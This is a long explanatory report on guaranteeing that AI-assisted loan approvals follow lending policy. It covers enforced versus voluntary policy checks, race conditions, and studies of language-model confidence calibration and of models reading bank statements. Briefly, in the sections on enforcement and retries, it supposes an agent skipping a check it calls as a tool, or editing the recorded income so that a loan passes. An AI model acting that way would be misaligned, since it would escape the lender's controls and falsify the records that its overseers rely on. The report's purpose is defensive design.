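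### The guarantee and its proof

The guarantee is that every executed approval satisfied every rule in force on the recorded inputs. In symbols, let R be the rules in force at the time of the check and x the recorded inputs. If the system pays out the loan, then

r(x) = true for every r in R

This follows from four assumptions:

- There is no path to a payout except through the check.
- Evaluation is deterministic, meaning that the same rules and inputs always give the same result.
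- The check never approves when it has failed or is unavailable.
- Nobody can alter the rules, the inputs or the log without authority.

Every loan the system pays out has satisfied every rule in force when it was checked, based on the inputs recorded in the log. The payment system pays only after it receives an approval from the check, and the check approves only if its run completes and every rule tests true. Nobody can tamper with the rules or the inputs, so the run used the rules in force and the inputs in the log. Evaluation is deterministic, so anyone who repeats the test will get the same result.

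This proof does not depend on the model, so the guarantee holds whether the model is good or poor, and it still holds if the lender replaces the model. For the same reason, the guarantee is not evidence that the model's recommendations are good.

Uchibeke sketches a proof of similar properties that assumes the surrounding software can be trusted, since an algorithm cannot prove that other programs will call it. Uchibeke founded a company that develops such checks, and several other authors in this field also work for vendors. Readers can verify the logic themselves, but whether the assumptions hold depends on each lender's system.

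### What the assumptions require

Kaptein and colleagues distinguish voluntary from enforced checks. An agent that calls the check as one of its tools can also skip it. To enforce the check, the lender has to place it between the agent and the payment system and withhold the payment credentials from the agent. The lender has to do the same for staff who can make manual payments.

The guarantee also depends on the form of the approval. In a loan example from *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* (2026), the payout step must first verify that a field called "approved" is true. This is safe only if no other software can set that field. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, proposes a stronger link, in which the software that carries out an action accepts only a signed decision for that exact action. Wu and colleagues also make each permission valid for a single use. With both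 protections, an approval for $20,000 cannot release $25,000, or release $20,000 twice. Banks that keep payout staff separate from the lending department apply the same idea to people.

Uchibeke allows rules to contain only comparisons and tests of whether a value is on a list, so that evaluation is deterministic and always finishes. The loan check in *A Process Harness for Uplifting Legacy Workflows to Agentic BPM* is only partly deterministic. An applicant needs a score above 0.60, or above 0.75 for a loan of more than $50,000. Ordinary code handles the usual case, but a language model handles cases where the score is missing or the stricter threshold applies. Loans over $50,000 therefore get the less predictable check, although comparing a score with 0.75 doesn't require a language model.

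In the Erste Bank prototype, a language model checks every rule. Such a check may catch many violations, but it has an error rate and the proof does not cover it. Voboril separates the extraction of rules from their application, so experts can inspect and correct the rules before they are applied. A lender could also have ordinary code apply the corrected rules wherever they compare numbers.

A platform that makes 6,000 loans a day and refuses to approve any while its policy check is down would delay about 250 loans for each hour of the outage. Kaptein and colleagues nevertheless consider refusal the only acceptable default where regulation requires guarantees. The log should give the outage as the reason, so that nobody mistakes the refusal for a finding about the applicant.

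Protecting the rules includes settling which ones are in force for each loan, which can depend on different dates. Fannie Mae, a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from American lenders, removed two minimum credit scores in its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes DU Version 12.0 November Update* (2025). The general minimum of 620 ended for files created on or after 16 November 2025. A minimum of 720 for certain owners of seven to ten financed properties ended for files submitted or resubmitted from the weekend of 15 November. A file created on 10 November and resubmitted on 20 November was therefore still subject to the 620 minimum but no longer to the 720 one. New requirements for manually underwritten loans, in a November 2026 letter listed in Fannie Mae's *Selling Policy Communications*, depend instead on when the lender sells the loan to Fannie Mae.

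Fatmi's records contain the exact action, the policy version, a snapshot of the data and the outcome. The policy version is needed to reconstruct a decision. An auditor can rerun the decision under the old rules to confirm it, or under new rules to see whether the loan would still pass.

Some lenders may want AI agents to write policy too, as the credit company Klivvr says its agents already do. Wu and colleagues separate a root policy from day-to-day rules, which can add conditions to the root policy but cannot remove or reinterpret any of it. An agent limited to adding day-to-day rules could therefore make lending stricter than the root policy requires, but not looser. Its rules could still exclude good borrowers, so the lender would have to monitor refusals.

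### An income error of $1,050

Suppose a document reader records the applicant's monthly income as $4,050 instead of $3,000. The calculated debt-to-income ratio falls from 58% to 43%, and the loan passes the 45% rule. The disputed applicant would still fail on credit score, but someone with the same finances and a score of 610 would get the loan. The guarantee would still hold, because the log would contain a correct calculation based on the wrong income, and a rerun would reproduce it exactly.

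Any recorded income above $3,867, an overstatement of 29%, would have been enough to pass the check. Fetching the income from the system of record does not protect against this error if the same document reader filled in that record.

Tracing each number to its source is a partial defence. In the software that Handschuh and colleagues use, the model must supply a quotation with each value, and a program checks that the quotation appears in the document and contains the value. This catches an invented figure, but not $4,050 if that amount appears on the payslip as the pay for an unusual month with overtime. Their catalogue lists "plausible but wrong" as a type of failure that no inspection of the model's reply can detect.

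A second source of data can help. If the bank statement shows salary deposits of $3,000, the two figures conflict, and the scheme of Wu and colleagues does not allow conflicting evidence to support an approval. The lender can then refer the case. This works only if the sources are independent, since a forger may alter both documents.

The definition of the ratio also affects how large an error must be to get an applicant past the rule. Fannie Mae's *B3-6-02, Debt-to-Income Ratios* (2025) includes the payment on the new loan. On the disputed loan, that payment is at least $333 a month, so even with the inflated income the ratio would be 51% and the applicant would fail. The recorded income would have to reach $4,607 for the applicant to pass. The stricter definition tolerates larger errors in the data, but it also rejects more applicants whose data are correct.

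Even a numerical rule can require judgment. Fannie Mae counts instalment debts with more than ten months left to run, and counts shorter ones only if the payments significantly affect the borrower's ability to meet other obligations. The car loan from the earlier example has only a month left, but its $600 payment takes a fifth of the applicant's income. The applicant's debt-to-income ratio is 58% with that payment and 38% without it. Software cannot apply this rule to the loan until someone at the lender replaces "significantly" with a number.

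### What a passed check does not establish

Wu and colleagues state that their specification does not establish that the evidence is true, that the policy is correct or that the outcome will be good. A lender with no rules satisfies the guarantee because there is nothing to violate, and so does a lender with a maximum debt-to-income ratio of 90%. Kaptein and colleagues note the opposite extreme, in which a system avoids every violation by blocking everything. A lender therefore needs other evidence that its thresholds are wise, and should count the good loans it loses as well as the bad ones it stops.

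Passing the policy check does not guarantee that a borrower will repay. Someone with a score of 610 and a ratio of 44% can pass the check and lose their job the week after the payout.

The check also cannot guarantee fairness. The same minimum score for everyone can exclude one community much more often than another, and a program that tests one application at a time cannot detect this disparity. Detecting it requires statistics on many decisions, including refusals.

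The check also tests only for problems that someone anticipated. For example, if an applicant borrowed from three other lenders this morning, the application passes when those loans have not yet reached the credit bureau and no rule covers very recent borrowing.

### Limits across many loans and changing data

Some rules apply to the lender's whole portfolio. Suppose the policy caps total lending to borrowers with credit scores below 660 at $10 million, and the lender has $9,970,000 outstanding. Two applicants with scores below 660 each request $20,000 at the same moment. Each check reads the same total, calculates that the new loan would bring it to $9,990,000, and approves. After both payouts the total is $10,010,000, which is over the cap, although each loan passed its check on the recorded inputs.

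Fernandez (2026) proves in *Atomic Decision Boundaries* that no system can guarantee a payout is still permissible when it is made if the check and the payout are separate steps and other processes can change the data in between. In the sequence of events used in the proof, the check allows an action, another process changes the data so that the action is no longer permissible, and the system carries it out anyway because it still holds the earlier approval. A more sophisticated rule would not help, since the original rule gave the right answer for the data at the time of the check. Repeating the check just before the payout shortens the time in which the data can change but does not eliminate it.

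The lender can prevent this by making the check and the resulting change a single indivisible step, for example with a database transaction or a lock. In the example, the first check to run would add its loan's $20,000 to the total in the same transaction that tests the cap. The second check would then calculate a total of $10,010,000 and reject its loan. If the approved loan fell through, the lender would subtract its $20,000 from the total. A small lender can avoid the problem by processing one application at a time, because Fernandez's result depends on other changes happening between the check and the payout.

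Large systems often keep several copies of shared data, and these copies may briefly disagree. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that the software they describe could therefore miss violations when many agents act at once.

Borrowers can also get around a limit by splitting a loan. Uchibeke's algorithm evaluates each action separately, and the paper warns that many small permitted transfers can together exceed an overall limit. If a lender refers every loan above $15,000 to a person, an applicant could take out two loans of $10,000 a day apart. To prevent this, the rule has to count everything the applicant has borrowed over a period. Concentration is a similar problem. A thousand borrowers who all work for the same employer may each pass every rule, and only a rule about the whole portfolio would limit that risk.

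An applicant's own data can also change between the check and the payout. For example, an applicant whose loan passes the check on Monday might take out a car loan from another lender on Wednesday, before the payout on Friday. Fannie Mae requires lenders to recalculate the debt-to-income ratio if they discover new debt or reduced income before the loan closes, and to underwrite the loan again if the ratio has risen beyond set tolerances.

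A lender can lock its own database records during a payout, but it cannot stop the applicant from signing a contract elsewhere. For outside data, the guarantee therefore covers only what the record contained when the lender fetched it. The lender can reduce the risk by setting a maximum age beyond which such records no longer support an approval.

Referral lengthens the gap between the policy check and the payout, because a reviewer may approve the loan days after the check. Fernandez proves that a referred case needs the same protection as an automatic one. The system must check the rules again on current data, in the same step that carries out the reviewer's decision.

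### The case against fixed thresholds

Any fixed threshold turns away some people who would have repaid. An applicant with a credit score of 599 is hardly riskier than one with 600, and someone who has rarely borrowed may have a low score because there is little evidence of how they repay. National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025) described removing the 620 minimum as a way to widen access for people with thin credit files. It also cited research suggesting that reliance on traditional scores can exclude otherwise qualified borrowers in communities of colour.

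Fannie Mae, a very large buyer of mortgages, set a serious precedent when it decided that its own risk assessment was a better guide than a single credit score. Its *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025) removed the minimum score only for loans that its Desktop Underwriter software assesses. Manually underwritten loans still have minimum scores. The software now applies a minimum standard based on a broader evaluation of credit risk, and the separate 50% ceiling on the debt-to-income ratio remains. Fannie Mae improved a rule and announced the date of the change, but it did not let a high score on an individual loan cancel the remaining rules.

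A deterministic rule can also take an applicant's strengths into account. For manually underwritten loans, Fannie Mae sets a maximum debt-to-income ratio of 36% but allows up to 45% if the borrower meets certain requirements for credit score and financial reserves. Software can test this as easily as a single limit. The disputed applicant, whose ratio is 58%, would fail the test.

A lender unsure about a new rule can test it before enforcing it. Kaptein and colleagues recommend running new policies in a mode that only flags violations. The lender would still make the loans that the new rule would have stopped, if its existing policy allowed them, and could later compare the default rate on those loans with the break-even rate.

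### Refusal, referral or a smaller loan

Refusing an application outright takes little work and is consistent. It suits rules such as a minimum legal age, where more evidence about the applicant's finances could not change the result. If the rule concerns a credit score or a debt ratio, the lender never hears an explanation that might have changed it.

Referral makes more sense when new evidence could correct an input. A final statement for the car loan would bring the disputed applicant's ratio within the limit, if the lender's policy allows it to leave out debts that are about to end. The applicant's credit score would still fail. A reviewer who approves the loan anyway is making an exception, so the lender can then guarantee only that every approval either satisfied every rule or carries an exception recorded by an authorised person. Erste Bank's policy lists 16 permitted exceptions in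 advance, which keeps the number of approvals with exceptions small. The benefit of referral depends on how well the reviewers judge.

In *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), the policy can also modify the proposed action. For a lender, the natural modification is a smaller loan. That would not get the disputed application approved, because borrowing less doesn't change the applicant's credit score or existing debts. Lending $5,000 instead of $20,000 would cut the loss on a default from $12,000 to $3,000. But at a 25% probability of default, the lender would still expect to lose $450, or nine cents per dollar lent, the same rate as on the larger loan.

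If an application fails a rule that depends on the loan amount, a smaller loan can pass. Suppose a lender limits debt payments, including those on the new loan, to 45% of income, and an applicant earns $3,000 a month and already pays $1,100 a month on debts. A $20,000 loan over five years would add at least $333 a month and bring the ratio to 48%. The limit leaves room for $250 a month, or $15,000 over five years before interest. Handschuh and colleagues suggest working out the permitted options first and letting the model choose among them. Here, ordinary code would calculate the maximum loan, the model could recommend any amount below it, and the full policy check would run again on the new proposal.

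In that design, the model also receives each refusal and its reason, and can try again up to a fixed number of times. This helps a lender if the model responds to "ratio above 45%" by proposing a smaller loan. It is dangerous if the model can change the recorded income instead, so the lender should not give it permission to edit the system of record.

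## Tests of whether language models' confidence matches their accuracy

A lender can use a language model's confidence score to pick out approvals for human review, but this helps only if the score tends to be lower when the model is wrong. Researchers test this by giving models questions with known answers, recording the model's confidence in each answer, and comparing those scores with the share of answers that are correct. Most tests from 2026 use the confidence a model states in writing, not its token probabilities.

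### Hard and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions, including trivia, logic puzzles and reading comprehension. On average, the models' stated confidence was 88% and their accuracy was 79%.

That average combines overconfidence on hard questions with underconfidence on easy ones. On logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, OpenAI's GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 86% and got 36% right. On reading passages from a college entrance exam, it stated 79% and got 93% right. Psychologists have long observed this pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It occurs because confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

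Puzzles and reading passages differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval that changes only the difficulty. The model learns a person's sex and an age the person has reached, guesses the age at death, and states how likely the guess is to fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. A wider margin makes the question easier. Official American life tables then give the true probability. For a guess k and a margin of r years, it is

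Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, summed over every age i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance that such a person lives to age i, and qᵢ is the chance of dying at that age after reaching it. With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were much better calibrated on LifeEval. Their expected calibration error averaged 0.037, against 0.150 for the other models. They may have done better partly because they remembered life-table figures. A language model used as a judge found clear use of specific figures from these tables in about 71% of the answers from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in none of GPT-4o's. The hard-easy effect remained after the researchers removed every answer that showed any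 sign of such knowledge.

A lender therefore cannot fix stated confidence by subtracting nine points from every score. Scores on hard cases would still be too high, and scores on easy cases would fall even further below the model's accuracy.

Some newer models are better calibrated than their predecessors. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), calibration error fell from 0.141 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.069 for Opus 4.6, and from 0.198 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.086 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a lighter model, had an error of 0.344. The human tester had the lowest error.

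### Confidence in a model's own answers

A loan system may ask a model for a recommendation and then ask the same model how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found that this arrangement inflates the confidence score. They tested six models that anyone can download on a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. For each question, they placed an answer either in the model's own turn or in the user's message, then asked the model how confident it was in that answer.

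Models gave the same answer a higher confidence score when it appeared to be their own. The difference averaged 18 percentage points when the model gave a percentage, and 27 points when it chose from a scale of words from "very low" to "very high". For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points.

The researchers repeated this for all four options of each question. Only one option can be right, so the four confidence scores should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, the totals ranged from 198% to 315% for answers in the model's turn, and from 135% to 243% for answers in the user's message. The researchers had put every option in the model's turn, including ones it would not have chosen, so attributing an answer to the model was enough on its own to raise the score.

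Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend presenting the model's answer as the user's before asking for a confidence score. A lender could easily do this by pasting the model's loan recommendation into a new session. The scores would probably still be too high, because the totals exceed 100%. Most of the problem comes from the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In a separate test of answer-token probabilities, that training added 0.13 to the average calibration error, and the chat format added about 0.03.

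### Whether models act on their stated confidence

Even an accurate confidence score does not ensure a sensible decision, because the decision also depends on how serious a mistake would be. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models take that into account. They gave ten models questions from Humanity's Last Exam, which is very hard even for experts; GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science; and GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems. They used all of GPQA Diamond and 128 questions from the other two sets.

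The instructions gave the model one point for a correct answer, took away λ points for a wrong one, and gave zero for abstaining. The researchers varied λ up to 100. If c is the model's confidence, the expected score for answering is

c − (1 − c) × λ

This is at least zero when c ≥ λ / (1 + λ). A model should therefore answer only if it is at least 50% confident when λ is 1, 91% when λ is 10, and 99% when λ is 100. The lender's break-even repayment rate of 88.2% is the threshold when λ is 7.5, because a default costs the lender 7.5 times what a good loan earns.

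The models still answered almost every question despite the penalty, and their stated confidence stayed about the same. The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided the points by 1 + λ to put different penalties on one scale. They also calculated what each model would have scored if software had applied the threshold to its stated confidence.

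| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions consistent with that confidence | Actual score | Score with threshold enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 76% | 12% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |

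GPT-5-nano's confidence was so low that it should have abstained on nearly every question, but it answered anyway. Enforcing the threshold externally removed almost all of its losses. Gemini 2.5 Flash acted in line with its confidence more often than any other model tested, but its confidence was badly wrong, so it still had heavy losses with the threshold enforced. An external threshold can therefore correct a model's failure to act on its confidence score, but not errors in the score itself. At these penalties, abstaining on every question would have scored zero, which is better than any of the ten models scored even with the threshold enforced.

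Enforcing a confidence threshold can also do harm. On the school mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano was underconfident, so the threshold discarded correct answers and slightly lowered its score. A lender with an underconfident model would lose good loans in the same way.

Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a deep-seated tendency to answer, which current training and leaderboards do little to correct. They acknowledge that a model's internal confidence estimate may differ from the number it writes, in which case its decisions could be more consistent than they look.

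*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence that models act on such an internal estimate. The researchers asked four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded their confidence, then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The confidence recorded in the first round predicted which questions the models declined in the second, and its effect was about ten times as large as those of other predictors, such as the question's topic. In one model, Gemma 3, the researchers also changed the internal activity associated with confidence. Raising it made the model abstain less, and lowering it made the model abstain more.

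Kumaran and colleagues either warned the models to be careful or gave them an explicit confidence threshold, while Wang and colleagues gave only the penalty and left the models to work out the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues also excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from their analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. Wang and colleagues found that all their models rarely abstained. A model may therefore be able to follow a threshold without being able to derive one from the cost of a default. The lender should calculate the threshold itself and use ordinary code to compare the score with it.

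### Confidence in separate claims

A model's summary of a loan application may state the applicant's employer, monthly income and the date a car loan ends. A single score for the whole summary does not show a reviewer which of these to check. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits each response into short factual claims and scores each one. The score is based on the model's confidence in the claim, how often the claim recurs when the model answers the question again, or a mixture of the two.

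With GPT-4o, the method had a calibration error of only 0.006 on ordinary trivia questions, using agreement between repeated answers to measure confidence. On questions built around false premises and common misconceptions, it used the model's stated confidence and had an error of 0.412. The difference in measures exaggerates the effect of the questions, but Abbasli and colleagues still found that GPT-4o made fluent, confident claims that were systematically wrong when the question misled it. A forged payslip misleads a model in a similar way. Cross-examination, which uses further questions to check an answer for contradictions, reduced the error on the misleading questions to 0.112. The researchers recommend using either cross-examination or outside evidence.

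Their results also show that a better-calibrated method can be worse at ranking correct answers above wrong ones. A common measure of ranking is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On the trivia questions, the method with the near-perfect calibration error of 0.006 scored 0.62 on this measure. The uncorrected probability of GPT-4o's whole answer had a calibration error of 0.090 but ranked better, at 0.77.

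### Ranking cases for review

Token probabilities offer the best case for using a confidence score in finance. *Out of the Black Box* (Chen, Didisheim and Somoza, 2026) tested GPT-4o on 100,000 news items about large companies, all published after the model's training data ended. The model had to answer "A" if the news was good for the share price and "B" if it was bad. The paper measured confidence as the distance between the probability of "A" and 0.5, and counted an answer as correct if the share price moved in the predicted direction the same day.

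The model was right about 50% of the time on the fifth of items where it was least confident and 64.5% of the time on the fifth where it was most confident. (The paper's introduction gives the 64.5% figure for the top tenth instead.) Share prices are very hard to predict, so this difference in accuracy is useful.

The probabilities themselves were far too high. In a follow-up experiment with slightly different prompts, GPT-4o assigned its chosen answers an average probability of about 0.98, yet even the most confident group in the main test was wrong more than a third of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore advise using the probabilities only to rank answers. If the disputed applicant's 0.97 is a token probability, it may be lower than most of the same model's scores.

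Stated confidence was less useful in this study. More than 35% of GPT-4o's stated scores were exactly 0.8, which makes it hard to rank the items by confidence. The researchers also ran the model 100 times on each of 500 news items on which it was nearly undecided. For the same item, its stated confidence was about 0.03 higher when it answered "A". In a simulated trading strategy, dropping the items with the lowest token-probability confidence raised the return relative to risk, but dropping those with the lowest stated confidence did not.

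Ranking proposed approvals by confidence score is useful when a lender has more of them than its staff can review. If staff can review 200 of the day's 1,000 proposals, they will probably find more mistakes among the 200 with the lowest scores than among 200 chosen at random. However, the disputed applicant's proposal could score too high to be reviewed, so ranking cannot replace the policy check.

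A more recent model shows the same combination of poor calibration and useful ranking. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open problems in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. It began work on them in August 2026, and the researchers' checks left 87 problems that were clearly stated and unsolved. The model solved nine (10.3%) with computer-checked proofs, although its average stated chance was 61.7%. Stating 50% for every problem would have produced a better Brier score. But the model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, and only five of the other 70.

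The ranking result is imprecise because it rests on nine successes. The severe overconfidence may also be partly due to how the model chose the problems. If it overrates some problems and underrates others, those it rates highly will include too many that it overrates. The same happens when a lender looks only at applications that a model has scored above a cut-off.

Ranking fails if nearly all the scores are the same. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) asked six leading models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each. The table compares OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol with Anthropic's Fable 5 when the folder held only the relevant documents.

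| Model and stated confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol, 90 or more | 123 | 98.5 | 83% |
| GPT-5.6-sol, below 90 | 0 | – | – |
| Fable 5, 90 or more | 97 | 94.5 | 95% |
| Fable 5, below 90 | 26 | 81.5 | 69% |

A rule that refers every answer with a confidence below 90 would have caught none of GPT-5.6-sol's 21 errors. With Fable 5, the rule would have referred 26 answers and caught eight of 13 errors. All six models became less accurate when the folder also held irrelevant documents. Under that condition, Fable 5's answers in the top band had an average confidence of 93.5 and were right 89% of the time.

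Sánchez later found that the automatic marking had rejected some correct answers because of their wording, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". The models were therefore somewhat less overconfident than these figures suggest. When the folder included irrelevant documents, the six models had stated a confidence of 80 or more for 72% of the answers marked wrong. After provisional corrections to the marking, the share is about half.

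### From test questions to loans

Researchers can check the model's answers immediately in nearly all these tests. Chen and colleagues only had to wait until the market closed. A platform that makes 6,000 loans a day would have 100,000 cases in about 17 days, but it would then wait months or years to learn which borrowers defaulted. By then it may have replaced the model, and the two versions of Claude Opus in *ConfidenceBench* show how much calibration can change between versions. The platform would never learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

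LifeEval is the test most like lending because models must estimate the probability of a future event in one person's life. The reasoning models' average confidence was 53.5%, and the average true probability of their guesses was 54.2%. But the models could have learned from life tables, which are public and cover the whole population, and no such table exists for loan applicants.

A model can also get every fact in a file right and still fail to predict whether the borrower will repay. The evidence applies most directly to questions a document can answer, such as whether the applicant's monthly income is $3,000. A lender can check a sample of those answers by hand the same day to see whether its own model's confidence scores separate the right answers from the wrong ones.

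## Tests of language models on loan applications

A language model that prepares a loan file has to answer many small questions about it, such as which deposits are wages and which payments go to other lenders. One wrong answer can change the applicant's debt-to-income ratio. *MortarBench* (Toles, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on such questions. The team came from Columbia University and the mortgage software company Tidalwave, which also helped fund the work.

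### Reading bank statements

The test has 47 questions, adapted from ones that users had asked a working mortgage chatbot. The questions include which deposits count as large and whether the payroll deposits match the employers named on the application. Each question appears in four cases, for a total of 188 cases, and each case has an application form and a 60-day bank statement. Because real statements are private, the researchers generated artificial ones with a mix of transactions similar to that in 300 real statements. A program then edited the documents to produce a chosen answer. For example, if a statement was supposed to contain three "buy now, pay later" payments, the program added or removed payments until there were exactly three.

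Most questions ask for a list of transactions, and a list can be partly right, so the researchers scored answers with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the transactions listed by the model that are correct, and recall is the share of all the correct transactions that the model listed.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a statement contains four payments to other lenders, and the model lists five transactions, three of them correct. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/4, and F1 is 0.67. A yes-or-no answer scores either 1 or 0.

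The best model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an average F1 of 80.8%. On the questions that ask for transactions, 37% of its answers included at least one wrong transaction, but none left out a correct one. A transaction wrongly listed as wages inflates the applicant's income, and one wrongly listed as a loan payment inflates their debt.

The researchers read Gemini's 36 wrong answers to these questions. In 12, it had put a transaction in the wrong category, such as counting a personal loan as "buy now, pay later". Another eight showed a lack of industry knowledge, such as treating every wire transfer as international. Letting the models search Fannie Mae's guide for lenders did not help. The guide mostly covers procedure and does not settle questions such as whether a monthly transfer to a roommate is rent.

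### A confidence filter and errors that repeat

Toles and colleagues then tried to remove the extra transactions with a confidence filter. The model lists every transaction that might be relevant and rates each from 1 to 5, giving a 5 only to those it can include without making assumptions. Ordinary code then deletes every transaction rated below 5.

| Model | F1 without filter | F1 with filter |
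|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.8% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 64.0% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.1% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51.2% | 59.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 38.5% | 42.4% |

The filter helped six of the seven models, although GPT-5.5's gain is small enough to be chance. DeepSeek did worse with the filter, because more of its answers contained at least one wrong transaction, even though it listed fewer wrong transactions per question. Some of the gains may not come from the confidence ratings, because the filter's instructions told the models to think out loud and the ordinary instructions told them not to. The researchers also chose the cut-off of 5 by trying several on Gemini, which may make that model's result look better than it should.

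Deleting doubtful transactions also removes some correct ones. The share of GPT-5.5's answers that left out a transaction rose from 1% to 8%, and Mistral's rose from 18% to 31%. When the question is about debts, each omission makes the applicant look safer. A lender could therefore use a strict cut-off for income, where wrongly including an item is the more dangerous mistake, and a lenient one for debts.

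A second experiment tested whether errors repeat. The researchers made two sets of documents for each question and answer, so that a model faced the same question with different statements. Gemini got the second version wrong 76.0% of the time when it had got the first wrong, but only 7.1% of the time when it had got the first right, a ratio of 10.7. The ratio would be 1 if errors were independent, and for the other six models it ranged from 3.0 to 6.8. Toles and colleagues conclude that most errors come from consistent false beliefs.

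Confidence scores based on agreement across repeated runs can reveal random errors, but not errors the model makes consistently. For example, a model that treats every wire transfer as international will flag a domestic one every time.

Part of the ratio may only reflect that some questions are harder than others, which would raise it even if the model were guessing. Taking the majority answer from repeated runs would still fail on the hard questions. If a model gets a yes-or-no question wrong 76% of the time, about 76 of 100 runs will give the wrong answer, so the majority answer will be wrong too. But a consistent error is fairly easy to find before the system goes live. A lender that tests the model on a few files with known answers will probably see the error and can then write a rule for that type of transaction.

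### Predicting repayment

Three studies compared how well language models and conventional models predict repayment, using accounts with known outcomes. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (AlMarri, Marti and colleagues, 2025) used three small open models to estimate the probability of full repayment on 79,200 LendingClub loans. *Counterfactual Analysis via Large Language Models* (Yang, 2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on 10,000 loans from the same lender. *When Does a Classifier Help an LLM?* (Datta and Prahallad, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 2,000 credit card customers.

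The table gives the probability that each model ranked a borrower who repaid as safer than one who defaulted. Random guessing would score 0.50. All three conventional models combine many decision trees fitted to past accounts.

| Study | Language model alone | Conventional model alone | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlMarri and colleagues | 0.67 (Gemma 2 9B, the best of three) | 0.73 | 0.70 |
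| Yang | 0.55 (GPT-3.5 as a credit expert) | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Datta and Prahallad | 0.72 (Claude Sonnet 5) | 0.79 | 0.78 |

The conventional model performed better in every comparison, and adding a language model to it did not improve the ranking. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since the conventional models were trained on tens or hundreds of thousands of past accounts and the language models were given at most 12 examples. But a lender with a loan history can also train a conventional model on its past accounts. In the study by AlMarri and colleagues, the data also included the risk grade that LendingClub had given each loan, which helped the language models. That grade influenced all three of them more than any other input.

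Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 47% of the 442 customers who defaulted, while the conventional model, a random forest, flagged 37%. Sonnet 5 therefore caught about 44 more defaulters, but it also wrongly flagged about 107 more customers who repaid. With the costs of the $20,000 loan described earlier, where a default costs 7.5 times what a good loan earns, the losses avoided would outweigh the earnings given up. But a lender can also catch more defaulters, and wrongly flag more good customers, by lowering the cut-off at which the forest flags someone. When Datta and Prahallad retrained the forest on data with more defaulters, it caught 56% of the defaulters in a larger test set.

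The best argument for using a language model is that it can read text that a formula cannot. These results leave that argument open because the researchers gave both kinds of model the same table of numbers. Datta and Prahallad note that letters or other free text might add information, but they did not test this.

The study by AlMarri and colleagues also bears on the disputed applicant's debt-to-income ratio of 58%. The researchers asked each model whether a higher ratio counts for or against repayment, and separately measured how the ratio affected its predictions. Gemma's answer was that a high ratio counts against repayment, but at the upper end of the range a higher ratio raised its estimate of repayment. A reviewer who read only Gemma's explanation would have been misled. The measurement used only 250 loans, and 99% of the loans in the full data had a ratio below about 36%, so the study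 doesn't show how these models would treat a ratio of 58%.

Sachan, Miller and Nguyen (2025), in *Responsible LLM Deployment for High-Stake Decisions by Decentralized Technologies and Human-AI Interactions*, trained a small Llama 3 model on financial reports from small businesses to predict whether a lender would choose "fund" or "reject". The model obtained an F1 of 0.816, which measures how well it predicted the lender's decisions, not which businesses repaid.

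### Weak applicants and missing information

Yang found the clearest evidence of optimism, although the model is several years old. When prompted to act as the borrower, GPT-3.5 predicted that 1.7% of the loans would default, but 12.3% did. When prompted to act as an expert in credit risk, it predicted 36.1% for the same loans. In both roles, it ranked borrowers little better than chance. A lender using such a model could shift its predictions from far too optimistic to far too pessimistic by rewriting one sentence of the prompt.

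Claude Sonnet 5 flagged about 20% of the credit card customers as likely to default, close to the 22% who did, so its predictions were not optimistic in the same way. Half of the 12 examples in its prompt were defaulters, which may have influenced this result.

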